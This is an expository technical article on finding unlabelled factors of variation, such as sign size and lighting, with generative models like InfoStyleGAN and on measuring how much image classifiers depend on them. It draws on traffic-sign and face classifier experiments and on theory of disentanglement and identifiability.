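# Finding unlabelled factors of variation and making image classifiers invariant to them

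## Nuisance factors, latent variables and invariance

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Developers train it on labelled examples and judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it classifies correctly. Because accuracy is an average, it can be high even if the classifier fails whenever a particular property of the picture changes, such as the lighting or the size of the object. Researchers have developed methods that find such properties when nobody has labelled them, measure how much the classifier depends on each, and retrain it to depend on them less.

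Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gets 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures right, an accuracy of 98%. Five hundred of the pictures show very small or very dark signs, and 150 of the 200 mistakes are among them. Accuracy is therefore 70% on those pictures and about 99.5% on the rest, a difference that the overall accuracy doesn't show. If the dataset records only the class of each sign, the developer has no size or brightness labels to group the mistakes by.

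Real benchmarks show the same pattern for size, usually in a milder form. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes, with signs from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, found that every method they compared, including human readers, did worst on the smallest signs. Newer networks still have this weakness. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), every model scored lower on crops below 30 × 30 pixels than on the full test set. On these crops, ResNet50, a standard image network, scored 87.68%, and the best model, CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, scored 93.13%. Paul and Burlina (2021), in *Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations*, found that accuracy fell to 65.80% in the worst size band of artificially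 generated signs but varied by only 3.33 points across size bands of real ones. Their traffic-sign study is the main case in what follows.

Darkness is a less certain source of error. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests a system that detects and tracks signs in video, gives two reasons why night need not be harder: signs reflect headlights and stand out against a dark background, and cars drive more slowly, so the camera gets more frames of each sign. It also warns that its night figure may understate the misses, because distant signs are hard to verify by hand in the dark too. GTSRB has no night pictures, and the most conspicuous lighting failure that Stallkamp and colleagues found came from too much light. A single right-of-way sign, so over-exposed in half its frames that the yellow centre had mostly gone, accounted for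 more than 15% of the best network's errors. Small size does not affect every model either. In the synthetic scenes of *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), the Qwen models read signs almost equally well at every distance up to 30 metres.

A developer's guess about which conditions matter has limited value, yet the usual remedies all start from one. To collect more data for a condition, developers must first know which condition to film. To balance groups, they weight each picture in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so that 500 dark signs count as much in total as 9,500 bright ones. They can compute these weights only after deciding that darkness defines a group and sorting the pictures by it.

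Tests are also limited to factors that someone has already identified. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021) started from a list of conditions to expect on the road, such as weather, rotated or damaged signs and worn sensors. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) divided its driving test into dense traffic, rain, unlit rural roads and unusual-looking signs. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) rendered 105,500 artificial sign images and recorded the imaging parameters for each. This let them vary one factor at a time, but only factors that engineers had built into the renderer, such as motion blur. As they increased the blur alone, the robustness score of a GTSRB-trained network fell from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.84.

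In GTSRB, the real obstacle is thinking to check factors such as size and brightness, not the lack of labels for them. Anyone who thinks of these factors can compute size from the annotated box around each sign and brightness by averaging the pixels.

### Factors and latent spaces

A factor of variation is a property in which images differ, such as brightness, pose or object size. It is a nuisance factor if changing it should not change the correct label, which is a judgement about the task. For example, the size of a stop sign in the picture is a nuisance, but its colour may well help to identify it. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) instead defines a nuisance statistically, as something that affects the image and is independent of the label. If most of the small signs in a dataset are speed limits, size carries information about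 the label, so it is not a nuisance under the statistical definition. It is still a nuisance under the first definition, because a speed limit sign remains one at any size. The first definition is better here because a network can learn this kind of correlation as a shortcut.

A generator is a model that turns a vector of numbers into an image, and an encoder turns an image into a vector. The space of these vectors is the latent space, and the individual numbers are latent variables. A traversal is a series of images generated by moving along one direction in this space while holding everything else fixed. Ideally, it shows a change in a single factor, such as a sign growing larger while its class, background and lighting stay the same. Disentanglement is the degree to which each latent variable changes only one factor, and it varies considerably between generators.

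Paul and Burlina write A_i for a real factor, which people can measure in photographs, and C_i for a discovered factor, which is a latent variable or direction found without factor labels. For example, sign area is an A_i, and a direction along which generated signs appear to grow is a C_i. Whether the two match has to be tested empirically.

A counterfactual image is a version of an image with one factor changed and the rest meant to stay the same. Ordinary datasets hardly ever contain one. GTSRB comes close because it has 30 frames of each physical sign, taken as the car approaches, so the sign grows from frame to frame. But nearer frames also tend to have more motion blur, and the light and viewing angle may shift, so if a classifier gets one frame right and another wrong, size may not be the cause. Generators are attractive because they can produce counterfactual images.

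### Three kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G receives a vector z of random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and outputs an image. The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

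where x is a real image and E stands for the average. As D improves at telling the two apart, G has to produce more realistic images to bring the quantity down. The latent variables are the entries of z. Together they determine the whole picture, but nothing in this objective ties any single entry to size or brightness. The basic design also lacks an encoder, so finding the z that would reproduce a given photograph takes a separate search or an additional network.

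A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder from the start. For each training image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent variable. The program draws a vector z from that normal distribution, and the generator, usually called the decoder here, reconstructs the image from z. The latent variables are again the entries of z, typically far fewer than the pixels. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for encoder distributions that stray from the standard normal. Because of the penalty, a new draw from the standard normal should also decode to a plausible image. Paul and Burlina see a trade-off between VAEs and GANs. A VAE has to reconstruct each image, so its latent variables should capture every important factor, though one variable may carry several at once, while a GAN offers more consistent control but may capture only some of the factors.

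Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, the program mixes a real image with random noise, in proportions ranging from almost no noise to almost all noise, and a network learns to predict the noise in the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Strictly, the latent variable is the initial noise, which has as many entries as the image, together with the partly denoised images from the intermediate steps. A factor such as sign size is hard to find there, so researchers often steer these models through another input, such as the vector that encodes a text prompt, or through the network's internal activations. Many large systems run the process on an autoencoder's compressed codes rather than on pixels, and "latent space" then usually means the space of those codes.

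### Three meanings of invariance

The term "invariant to a factor" has quite different meanings when applied to classifiers. One is equal accuracy, which means that the classifier is right equally often at every value of the factor. Paul and Burlina measure departures from equal accuracy with the accuracy gap. They divide the factor's range into bins, usually ten, and subtract the lowest accuracy in any bin from the highest.

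The equal-output requirement applies to each image individually. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a predictor f as counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z. The paper's experiments use text, but the definition applies unchanged to images.

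The remaining meaning concerns the classifier's features, which are the internal numbers it uses to compute its answer. Features are factor-free if nobody could work out the factor's value from them.

Equal accuracy can hold while equal output fails. Take ten signs, each in a large and a small version that are otherwise identical, and a classifier with these results:

| Signs | Large version | Small version |
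|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 to 8 | right | right |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right |

Accuracy is 80% at both sizes, so the accuracy gap is zero, yet the answer changes for four signs out of ten when only the size changes. The answer can change only if it is wrong for at least one of the two versions, so a classifier with accuracy a at both sizes changes its answer on at most 2(1 − a) of the signs. This limit is 40% at 80% accuracy and 4% at 98%. For a very accurate classifier, the two meanings are therefore nearly the same with respect to the chosen class, though the class probabilities can still change.

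Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, for a classifier with two possible outputs, requiring statistical independence between output and factor puts no bound on how often changing the factor changes the output. In one of their examples, two separate coin flips set the factor and an unrelated variable to 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The output is independent of the factor, because it is 1 half the time at either value of the factor, but it still changes whenever the factor changes and the other variable stays fixed.

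Suppose the correct label now replaces the coin, with 0 for a large sign and 1 for a small one. The output matches the label on every large sign and contradicts it on every small one. A network with this bit as its only feature would have factor-free features, but its accuracy gap would be 100 points and its answer would change whenever the size changed. Requiring independence within each class, rather than over all images together, rules this case out.

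According to Veitch and colleagues, the kind of independence to require depends on the causal direction. If the label causes the input, a counterfactually invariant predictor must be independent of the factor within each class. This applies to traffic signs, because the sign on the pole determines what the camera records. If the input causes the label, the predictor must in some cases be independent of the factor across all examples together. Enforcing the wrong condition may discard information that the classifier needs. The right condition is necessary for invariance, but it does not guarantee that the classifier gives the same output when the factor changes.

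### KL divergence and mutual information

A classifier normally outputs a probability for each class, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

Say a classifier with two classes outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a large sign and (0.6, 0.4) for the same sign made small. Then

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226 nats,

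a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The classifier picks the first class both times, so neither accuracy nor the chosen label registers any change, while the divergence does. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is also lopsided: with the two outputs swapped the result is about 0.311. The penalty in a variational autoencoder is a KL divergence too, between the encoder's distribution and the standard normal.

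Mutual information, I(a;b), measures how much knowing b reduces uncertainty about a. It equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of a given b and the overall distribution of a. If large and small signs are equally common and the classifier draws its answer at random from the probabilities above, the overall distribution of answers is (0.75, 0.25). The distributions for the two sizes diverge from it by about 0.072 and 0.054 nats, so the answer carries about 0.063 nats of information about size. An answer that fully revealed the size would carry ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

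Factor-free features are features z for which I(z;n) = 0, where n is the nuisance. For features that keep all the information the image x holds about the label y, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

The right-hand side is the same for every nuisance. Reducing what the features encode about the image beyond what the label requires therefore limits how much information they can contain about any nuisance, including ones nobody has thought of, provided the nuisance is independent of the label and affects the features only through the image.

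Computing mutual information exactly is usually infeasible for images because it requires the joint probabilities. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) and *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) both instead use a second network to predict one quantity from the other. How well it predicts gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, so if it fails to predict the factor, the features may still contain information that the network is too weak to extract.

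### Find, measure, intervene

Paul and Burlina (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, combine these ideas in three steps. First, they train a generator without factor labels and take its latent variables as candidate factors. They then generate images at different values of each candidate and measure how much the classifier's accuracy depends on the value. Finally, for the candidates that affect accuracy most, they change the training data or loss and retrain the classifier. Later methods use variations of these steps.

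The measuring step depends heavily on the generator. If it draws small signs badly, the classifier will do worse on them for reasons unrelated to real small signs. Someone also has to look at the traversal and decide what a given C_i represents. Paul and Burlina identified one of theirs as sign size by eye, and only then could they check it against sign area in real photographs.

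## Finding factors with InfoStyleGAN, and the limits of finding them without labels

In an ordinary GAN, nothing links each latent variable to a specific property of the image. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) reserved a few of the generator's inputs and rewarded the generator when a second network could recover their values from the image, which is possible only if those inputs change something visible. Without labels, InfoGAN separated pose from lighting in rendered 3D images, and it found eyeglasses, hairstyles and emotions in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs.

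Paul, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery, Control, and Disentanglement of Semantic Attributes*, applied the idea to StyleGAN, a later GAN that produces larger and more realistic images. They called the combination InfoStyleGAN, and Paul and Burlina later used it to test their traffic-sign and face classifiers.

### Reading the factors back from the image

Each training step starts by independently drawing a noise vector Z′ from a normal distribution and a shorter random vector C, whose entries C_1, C_2 and so on are the candidate factors. The generator G turns the pair into an image, which goes to the discriminator D as in any GAN. An auxiliary network Q receives the same image, without Z′ or C, and outputs a probability for each possible value of each factor. The loss falls when Q gives high probability to the values in C.

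Q can lower this loss by predicting the C_i from images more accurately, and G can lower it by generating images that make the C_i easier to predict, for example by opening the mouth a little wider when C_3 is higher. G could also encode C_3 as a bright pixel in the corner, but D would learn to classify such images as fake, since photographs don't have that pixel. G therefore mostly encodes the C_i in properties that vary among real images, which is why the C_i are candidates for factors of variation.

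StyleGAN first passes its input through a mapping network, which produces a "style" vector of 512 numbers. This vector influences the image at every scale, from coarse properties such as skin tone to fine ones such as hair. StyleGAN can mix the styles of two inputs in one image, but Paul and colleagues turned this off because a mixed image has no single C for Q to recover. For CelebA they used 18 factors: seven with two values, one with three, and ten continuous ones drawn from a uniform distribution. For each continuous factor, Q outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

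The full objective is

min over G and Q, max over D: V(D, G) − β L_info(G, Q),

where V is the usual GAN quantity, β is a weight (1 in InfoStyleGAN), and

L_info = E[ln Q(C | G(Z′, C)) − ln p(C)].

For a factor that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, −ln p(C) = ln 2. If Q assigns 0.9 to the right value on every image, L_info is ln 0.9 + ln 2, or about 0.588 nats. If Q always assigns 0.5 to each value, L_info is zero. Confident mistakes lower L_info sharply. If Q assigns 0.9 to one of the two values on every image but picks the right one on only 90% of images, L_info drops to about 0.368 nats.

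L_info is a lower bound on the mutual information between the factors and the generated image X̂, because

I(C; X̂) = L_info + E[KL(p(C | X̂) ‖ Q(C | X̂))],

and a KL divergence is never negative. When Q gives 0.9 to the right value every time, the image in fact reveals the factor completely, since one could simply take whichever value Q favours. The true mutual information is therefore ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the missing 0.105 is the divergence between certainty and Q's 0.9. Training Q narrows this gap, while training G raises the information itself.

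### Control and disentanglement

According to Paul and colleagues, earlier work had confused two properties. By control they mean high mutual information between C and the image. By disentanglement they mean low total correlation, which for a given image x is

TC(C | x) = KL(p(C | x) ‖ Π p(C_i | x)).

The total correlation given the image is zero when, once the image is known, learning one factor's value gives no further information about the others. The factors can control the image even when it is not zero. For example, if C_1 and C_2 are two fair binary factors and the generated face smiles exactly when they are equal, the smile gives ln 2 nats of information about the pair but none about either factor alone, and the total correlation is also ln 2.

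Their Lemma 1 shows that the InfoGAN objective discourages this kind of code. It assumes a factorised Q, one that gives each factor its own probabilities and multiplies them. On the smiling faces such a Q cannot do better than 0.5 for each factor, so L_info is zero and G gains nothing from the code. The general proof rests on an exact split:

I(C; X̂) = E[TC(C | X̂)] + Σ I(C_i; X̂).

A factorised Q can capture at most the sum on the right, so L_info is at most I(C; X̂) minus the average total correlation. The average total correlation therefore cannot exceed the gap between I(C; X̂) and L_info. If L_info reaches I(C; X̂), the total correlation must be zero for almost every image.

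The lemma applies only when the factors are discrete, Q is factorised and the bound is tight. If an image reveals a continuous factor exactly, the mutual information between them is infinite, so the bound can never be tight. Most of the factors that mattered in the experiments were continuous. On CelebA, the continuous factors produced the most interesting changes, while the discrete ones mainly altered the pose. On the other dataset, Stanford Cars, all 20 factors were continuous. Paul and colleagues also found that training had not fully maximised L_info on CelebA. They offer the lemma as insight into why control encourages disentanglement, without claiming that the two are equivalent.

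Even if all three assumptions held, each factor might still change several things at once. Consider this code:

| C_1 | C_2 | Generated face |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | neutral, no glasses |
| 0 | 1 | smiling, glasses |
| 1 | 0 | smiling, no glasses |
| 1 | 1 | neutral, glasses |

Both factors are visible in every face, so Q can recover them with near certainty, L_info approaches its maximum of 2 ln 2, and the total correlation is zero. Yet changing C_2 always changes both the glasses and the smile. Low total correlation is therefore a weaker property than disentanglement, if disentanglement means that each latent variable controls one visible change. If a classifier fails when C_2 changes, the cause might be the glasses or the smile.

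### Results on faces and cars

Paul and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image network computes from real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better. They also report precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. The InfoGAN in this comparison is their own version, the same network with the styles disabled.

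| Generator, trained on CelebA | FID | Precision | Recall | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 9.08 | 0.720 | 0.306 | no factors |
| InfoGAN | 9.91 | 0.654 | 0.291 | 0.024 |
| InfoStyleGAN | 9.90 | 0.629 | 0.319 | 0.034 |
| InfoStyleGAN, discrete factors only | 14.3 | 0.635 | 0.226 | 0.00012 |

Adding the factors to StyleGAN made the images slightly worse. Recall matters more for finding factors, because a property that never appears in the generated images cannot become a discovered factor. But recall depends heavily on how strictly closeness is defined. With a looser setting, InfoStyleGAN's recall rises from 0.319 to 0.562.

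The mutual information gap (MIG) measures how much the information about each labelled attribute is concentrated in a single latent variable. Paul and colleagues used CelebA's labels for 40 attributes, such as smiling, only for scoring. For each attribute, they calculated its mutual information with each latent variable C_i, subtracted the second-highest value from the highest, and divided by the attribute's entropy, which is the information needed to determine the attribute fully. The MIG is the average of the results over all attributes. If half the faces smile, the entropy of smiling is 0.693 nats. If the highest value were 0.20 nats and the second-highest 0.05, the gap for smiling would be 0.15/0.693, or about 0.22.

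InfoStyleGAN's 0.034 is well below that. The closest match between any discovered factor and any of the 40 attributes was 0.059. A low MIG can mean that the factors are entangled, or that they are disentangled but correspond to properties nobody labelled. Paul and colleagues consider the discrete-only version's score inconclusive because of the second possibility. Still, the version that meets the lemma's condition on the factors has the worst image quality of the four. InfoStyleGAN's lead over InfoGAN is also uncertain, because Paul and colleagues report only one MIG per architecture and no spread across training runs.

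The traversals look better than the scores. One continuous factor tilts the head up and down and another widens the smile, with similar effects on different faces. But tilting the head also makes some faces more masculine, and widening the smile also changes hair colour and, in one row, adds glasses. Paul and colleagues attribute this remaining entanglement, which their lemma permits, to the loose bound. A tight bound would not have ruled it out either, as the code with glasses and smiles above shows.

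Q largely failed on Stanford Cars, a dataset of about 16,000 photographs of vehicles. The best L_info was roughly 0.1 for all 20 factors together, less than a fifth of what one binary factor yields when Q assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right value. Paul and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small for G to learn how to combine attributes realistically, so that training favoured realism over readable factors.

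In a related test, they trained on small vehicles and tried to detect large ones as anomalies. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The outputs of Q scored between 0.33 and 0.35, worse than guessing, while features from the last dense layer of D, which shares its weights with Q, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The network therefore had features that distinguish vehicle size, but the factors did not capture them.

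### Why images alone cannot settle the factors

The mixed code for smiles and glasses is an example of a general problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density can be recombined into new variables that each depend on every old one but have exactly the same joint distribution. There are infinitely many ways to do this. A representation that separates the old variables mixes the new ones. But a generator built on the new variables can produce the same images with the same frequencies, so the images give no reason to prefer either set.

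Lighting and size make this concrete. Let L be the lighting of a traffic sign and S its size, both standard Gaussian and independent of each other, and define

U = (L + S)/√2 and V = (L − S)/√2.

U and V each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent and have the same joint distribution as L and S. If G(L, S) generates the signs, then G′(U, V) = G((U + V)/√2, (U − V)/√2) generates the same signs with the same frequencies. The picture with L = 1 and S = 1, for example, has U ≈ 1.41 and V = 0. Increasing U makes signs brighter and larger, while increasing V makes them brighter and smaller. More photographs would not help to decide between the two descriptions, because both predict the same distribution of photographs.

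InfoStyleGAN's use of uniform distributions does not prevent this problem, because one can convert each uniform variable into a Gaussian one, rotate the pair as above, and convert the results back.

Locatello and colleagues then tested the methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the VAE, six strengths of each variant's disentangling penalty, seven datasets with known factors, and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed fixes the random numbers used in training, such as the starting weights. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the seed. In many cases, a model with poor settings scored higher than one with good settings because of the seed.

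A developer without labels also has no reliable way to recognise a run that happened to separate the factors well. Locatello and colleagues compared scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, with disentanglement scores that do, and found no consistent relation. They also chose settings on one dataset with known factors and used them on another. This did at least as well as a random choice 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if the disentanglement measure also changed. Choosing settings on the same dataset with the same measure raised the figure to 80.7%, but requires labels for that dataset.

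Total correlation did poorly here too. For most methods, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the randomly sampled latent vectors but raised that of the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation. Higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably let a later classifier learn from fewer examples.

All these models were VAEs, and most of the images were simple or artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how much InfoStyleGAN varies between seeds. But it does make a single training run weak evidence, because a difference of 0.01 in MIG between two architectures could easily come from the seed.

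### Assumptions that restore an answer

The theorem covers only what the distribution of images can establish, so a particular training method may still favour one set of factors. InfoStyleGAN's factorised Q can create such a preference. Suppose estimates of lighting and size from an image have independent errors, with variances of 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. The errors in U and V then have a correlation of 0.6, which a factorised Q cannot represent, and L_info is about 0.22 nats lower for U and V than for L and S. Training should therefore favour lighting and size. If the two error variances were equal, there would be no such preference.

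In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) accept that such built-in preferences, or inductive biases, may be enough in practice. Their theorem does not account for any special structure in real images. But a bias helps only if it suits both the data and the model.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proposes one such bias as the definition of a factor. Each latent variable has a list of how much every pixel changes when that variable moves slightly, and the lists for any two variables must be orthogonal, meaning that the products of matching entries add up to zero. If this holds for lighting and size, it fails for U and V unless small steps in lighting and size change the pixels by equal total amounts.

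They prove that orthogonality identifies independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian, so their result doesn't cover the example with two Gaussian factors. Orthogonality doesn't determine the order of the factors or the scale on which each is measured, which may be stretched unevenly. The factors may also depend on each other if they have a bounded range and every combination of values can occur. The proofs also assume a smooth, invertible generator and restrict how factors may interact.

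Simon and colleagues tested this on 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that convert noise into data. They trained the flows on artificial data with 3, 6 or 9 known factors. Flows without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data just as well as flows with it but failed to recover the factors, while the penalised flows often came close to full recovery, even for dependent factors. They also tested a VAE, where orthogonality comes from a restriction that makes the encoder treat the latent variables as independent for each image. When they removed this restriction, average MIG over ten seeds fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites, a set of simple 2D shapes, and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3DShapes. The scores varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.179 for the 0.228 average.

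They describe these results as a challenge to the impossibility claim. But Locatello and colleagues ruled out only learning without inductive biases, and orthogonality is an inductive bias. The disagreement is about whether photographs satisfy the orthogonality condition. Lighting and size may not satisfy it. When a bright sign grows against a dark background, the pixels at its edge get brighter, and stronger light brightens those pixels too. The two lists of pixel changes overlap, so the condition fails for two factors that most people would consider distinct.

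Another approach restricts the kind of generator and the shape of the latent distribution. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) assumes a generator made of flat pieces, as in networks with ReLU activations, and latent vectors that fall into several Gaussian clusters. A single round Gaussian cloud looks the same after a rotation, but two or more clusters generally don't. Under further conditions on how the pieces meet, the images determine the latent distribution and the generator up to one affine map, which is a linear transformation plus a shift. That map can still mix lighting with size. To reduce it to reordering, rescaling and shifting, Wu also assumes that the latent variables are independent within each cluster. The proofs require perfect knowledge of the image distribution and as many latent dimensions as data dimensions, whereas InfoStyleGAN turns 512 numbers into tens of thousands of pixel values.

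Side information can replace some of these assumptions. As *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) recounts, Hyvärinen and colleagues showed in 2019 that an observed auxiliary variable can identify the factors if the factors are independent given that variable and their distributions vary enough with it. Suppose the camera records the time of day. At noon, lighting (L) and size (S) both have variance 1, but in the evening the variance of L rises to 4. U and V then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the evening, so they are no longer independent and cannot be the true pair. Two periods are enough here because the only alternative to L and S is one particular rotation of them. According to Wu, the general theorems need more than 2d periods or groups for d Gaussian factors, so more than four for lighting and size.

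Medical researchers have used a patient's cohort in a similar way. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies an unrecorded disease state, up to a relabelling of the states, from at least three groups of patients enrolled differently. In one simulation with a reversed enrolment pattern, correcting for enrolment raised the model's AUC for the hidden state from 0.043 to 0.883. However, the simulation supplied the latent coordinates. Recovering them from scans and laboratory values is a separate problem, which the proof assumes is solved.

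The simplest remedy is a little supervision. Locatello and colleagues recommend a few labels, or weaker hints such as which images belong together. A few photographs with measured brightness would show that U is not lighting. GTSRB has weaker hints of this kind, because it includes series of frames of the same sign. Both forms of supervision require someone to have thought of the factor, or at least to have data in which it varies while other things stay fixed.

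### Recovery when the truth is known

If a dataset records a nuisance factor, a method for finding unlabelled factors can be tested fairly by hiding the record and then comparing it with what the method finds. Rudravaram, Ramadass and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes*, using 7,416 brain scans from 13 studies. Each scan yields a connectome, a table of how strongly the regions of the brain connect. The scans came from 25 "sites", or combinations of scanner and protocol, which the researchers aimed to recover without site labels.

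Their model is a VAE with a discrete latent variable that assigns each scan to one of a fixed number of classes, and continuous latent variables that describe the remaining variation. By default, such a model tends to encode almost everything in the continuous variables and make little use of the classes. Rudravaram and colleagues therefore scale the continuous variables to zero at the start of training and gradually restore them, so that the model relies on the classes first.

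With 25 classes, the adjusted Rand index between the classes and the true sites was 0.53. This index compares two groupings of the same items and is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one, so the classes recovered much of the site structure, but far from all. The significance test compares 1,000 resamples of the same scans, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with another training seed.

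Some of the match between classes and sites may come from differences between the people scanned rather than between the scanners. One study scanned preschool children, while others recruited older adults, including people with Alzheimer's disease. However, the continuous latent space separated two main types of scan, and within one type it ordered the scans smoothly by settings such as echo time, which supports Rudravaram and colleagues' interpretation. They acknowledge that scanning differences dominate the latent space and leave biological differences poorly represented, so a weaker nuisance factor might not have shown up.

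Other hidden structure can be recovered under stronger assumptions about the data. Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits and trained a model to restore the layout. The model relied on two regularities of images: neighbouring points resemble each other, and the statistics stay the same when the picture shifts. It recovered the digits, though possibly rotated, mirrored or with the axes swapped. This ambiguity is harmless here because a reader can recognise a mirrored digit, whereas a mixture of lighting and size is harder to spot in a traversal.

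### Choosing the number of factors

A developer has to choose how many factors to look for before training starts. Rudravaram and colleagues varied the number of classes from 5 up to the true number, 25. With few classes, their method did no better than much simpler ones, such as compressing the data linearly and then clustering it, because every method had to merge many sites. Their model did better from about 20 classes onwards. However, they knew the true number, which a developer looking for unknown nuisances would not, and they did not test more than 25 classes.

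The capacity of the rest of the model also matters. In an older version of the same kind of VAE, the user sets by hand how much information the continuous variables can hold. With this limit set to 50, the classes matched the sites reasonably well. At 500 and 2,000, the continuous variables held increasingly more information, and the model grouped different sites into the same class, even though the number of classes was right.

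Theory offers little guidance on this choice. Wu leaves the number of clusters open but assumes that the true and learned models have the same number of latent dimensions. Simon and colleagues likewise compare only models with the same number of factors. Their guarantees don't cover a developer who asks for 18 factors when the data have 12 or 40.

InfoStyleGAN can fail if it has too many factors or too few. With too many, several may split one property between them. Paul and colleagues describe a case in which all the factors control the skin of a face, one its tone, another its texture and another its glare. With too few, G can still generate the remaining properties, but it has to control them through the noise vector Z′ or through a factor that already controls something else. If Z′ controls sign size, the size varies at random in every generated test set, and no traversal of a C_i will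 show that the classifier depends on it.

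## Measuring sensitivity in a traffic-sign and a face classifier

Paul and Burlina tested two classifiers. One sorts GTSRB images into 43 classes of traffic sign, and the other labels people in CelebA portraits as young or old. Both are ResNet50 networks that were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The sign data had 45,322 images for training and validation and 10,112 for testing, all at 64 × 64 pixels. The face data had 162,121 training images and 39,201 test images at 128 × 128 pixels. The classifiers were right on 98.49% of the real test signs and 81.34% of the real test faces.

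For comparison, the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which created the GTSRB dataset, lists 98.84% for human readers and 99.71% for the best network on its public leaderboard. Those scores come from a fixed test set of 12,630 images, and no physical sign in it also appears in the training set. Stallkamp and colleagues required this separation because the 30 frames of one sign are not independent. Paul and Burlina's test set has a different size, their counts add up to more images than the 51,840 in the benchmark, and they don't say how they divided the images. If frames of the same sign ended up in both training and test sets, 98.49% overstates how well their classifier reads new signs.

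### The test on generated images

For each dataset, the researchers trained an InfoStyleGAN with ten continuous factors, C_1 to C_10. The generator also took the class label as an input, so they could generate a stop sign, for example, and know its correct label without anyone labelling the image.

Paul and Burlina generated 101,120 sign images, ten times as many as in the real test set, with the same mix of classes. The factors had followed a normal distribution during training, but for the test they drew each factor uniformly from −2 to 2. They explain that this range covers most of the normal distribution and leaves out extreme values, where the images look less realistic.

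Next they divided the range of C_1 into ten bins, each 0.4 wide, and computed the accuracy in each. They repeated this with the same images for C_2 through C_10. Each bin holds about 10,112 images, in which the class and the other nine factors vary at random. If accuracy differs between two bins of C_1 by more than chance, the difference must come from whatever C_1 changes in the image. Photographs don't allow this inference, because the small signs in a dataset may also be the dark ones.

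For each factor, they report the minimum accuracy, which is the accuracy in the worst bin, and the gap between the best and worst bins. The gap alone can mislead, because a classifier that is only 70% accurate in every bin has a gap of zero. Both measures come from earlier work on fairness between groups of people. *TARA* (Paul, Hadzic and colleagues, 2020) justifies the minimum with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement does as much as possible for whoever is worst off.

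The gap also uses only two of the ten bins and ignores their order, so it doesn't show whether accuracy falls steadily or drops sharply at one end. Each bin also averages over the other nine factors. If a classifier failed only on signs that were both small and dark, the large or well-lit signs in each bin would hide much of the failure. The 101,120 images would be enough to check pairs of factors, with about 1,011 images for each combination of two bins, but Paul and Burlina report only single factors.

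### The ranking

| Classifier | Factor | Looks like | Accuracy gap | Lowest bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | C_1 | sign size | 22.93 | 65.80 | 88.73 |
| Signs | C_7 | lighting | 18.46 | 69.37 | 87.83 |
| Signs | C_5 | lighting | 13.47 | 72.19 | 85.66 |
| Signs | other seven | not named | 0.71 to 1.34 | 81.81 to 82.12 | 82.76 to 83.27 |
| Faces | C_5 | lighting | 8.77 | 69.80 | 78.57 |
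| Faces | C_4 | skin colour | 7.20 | 70.09 | 77.29 |
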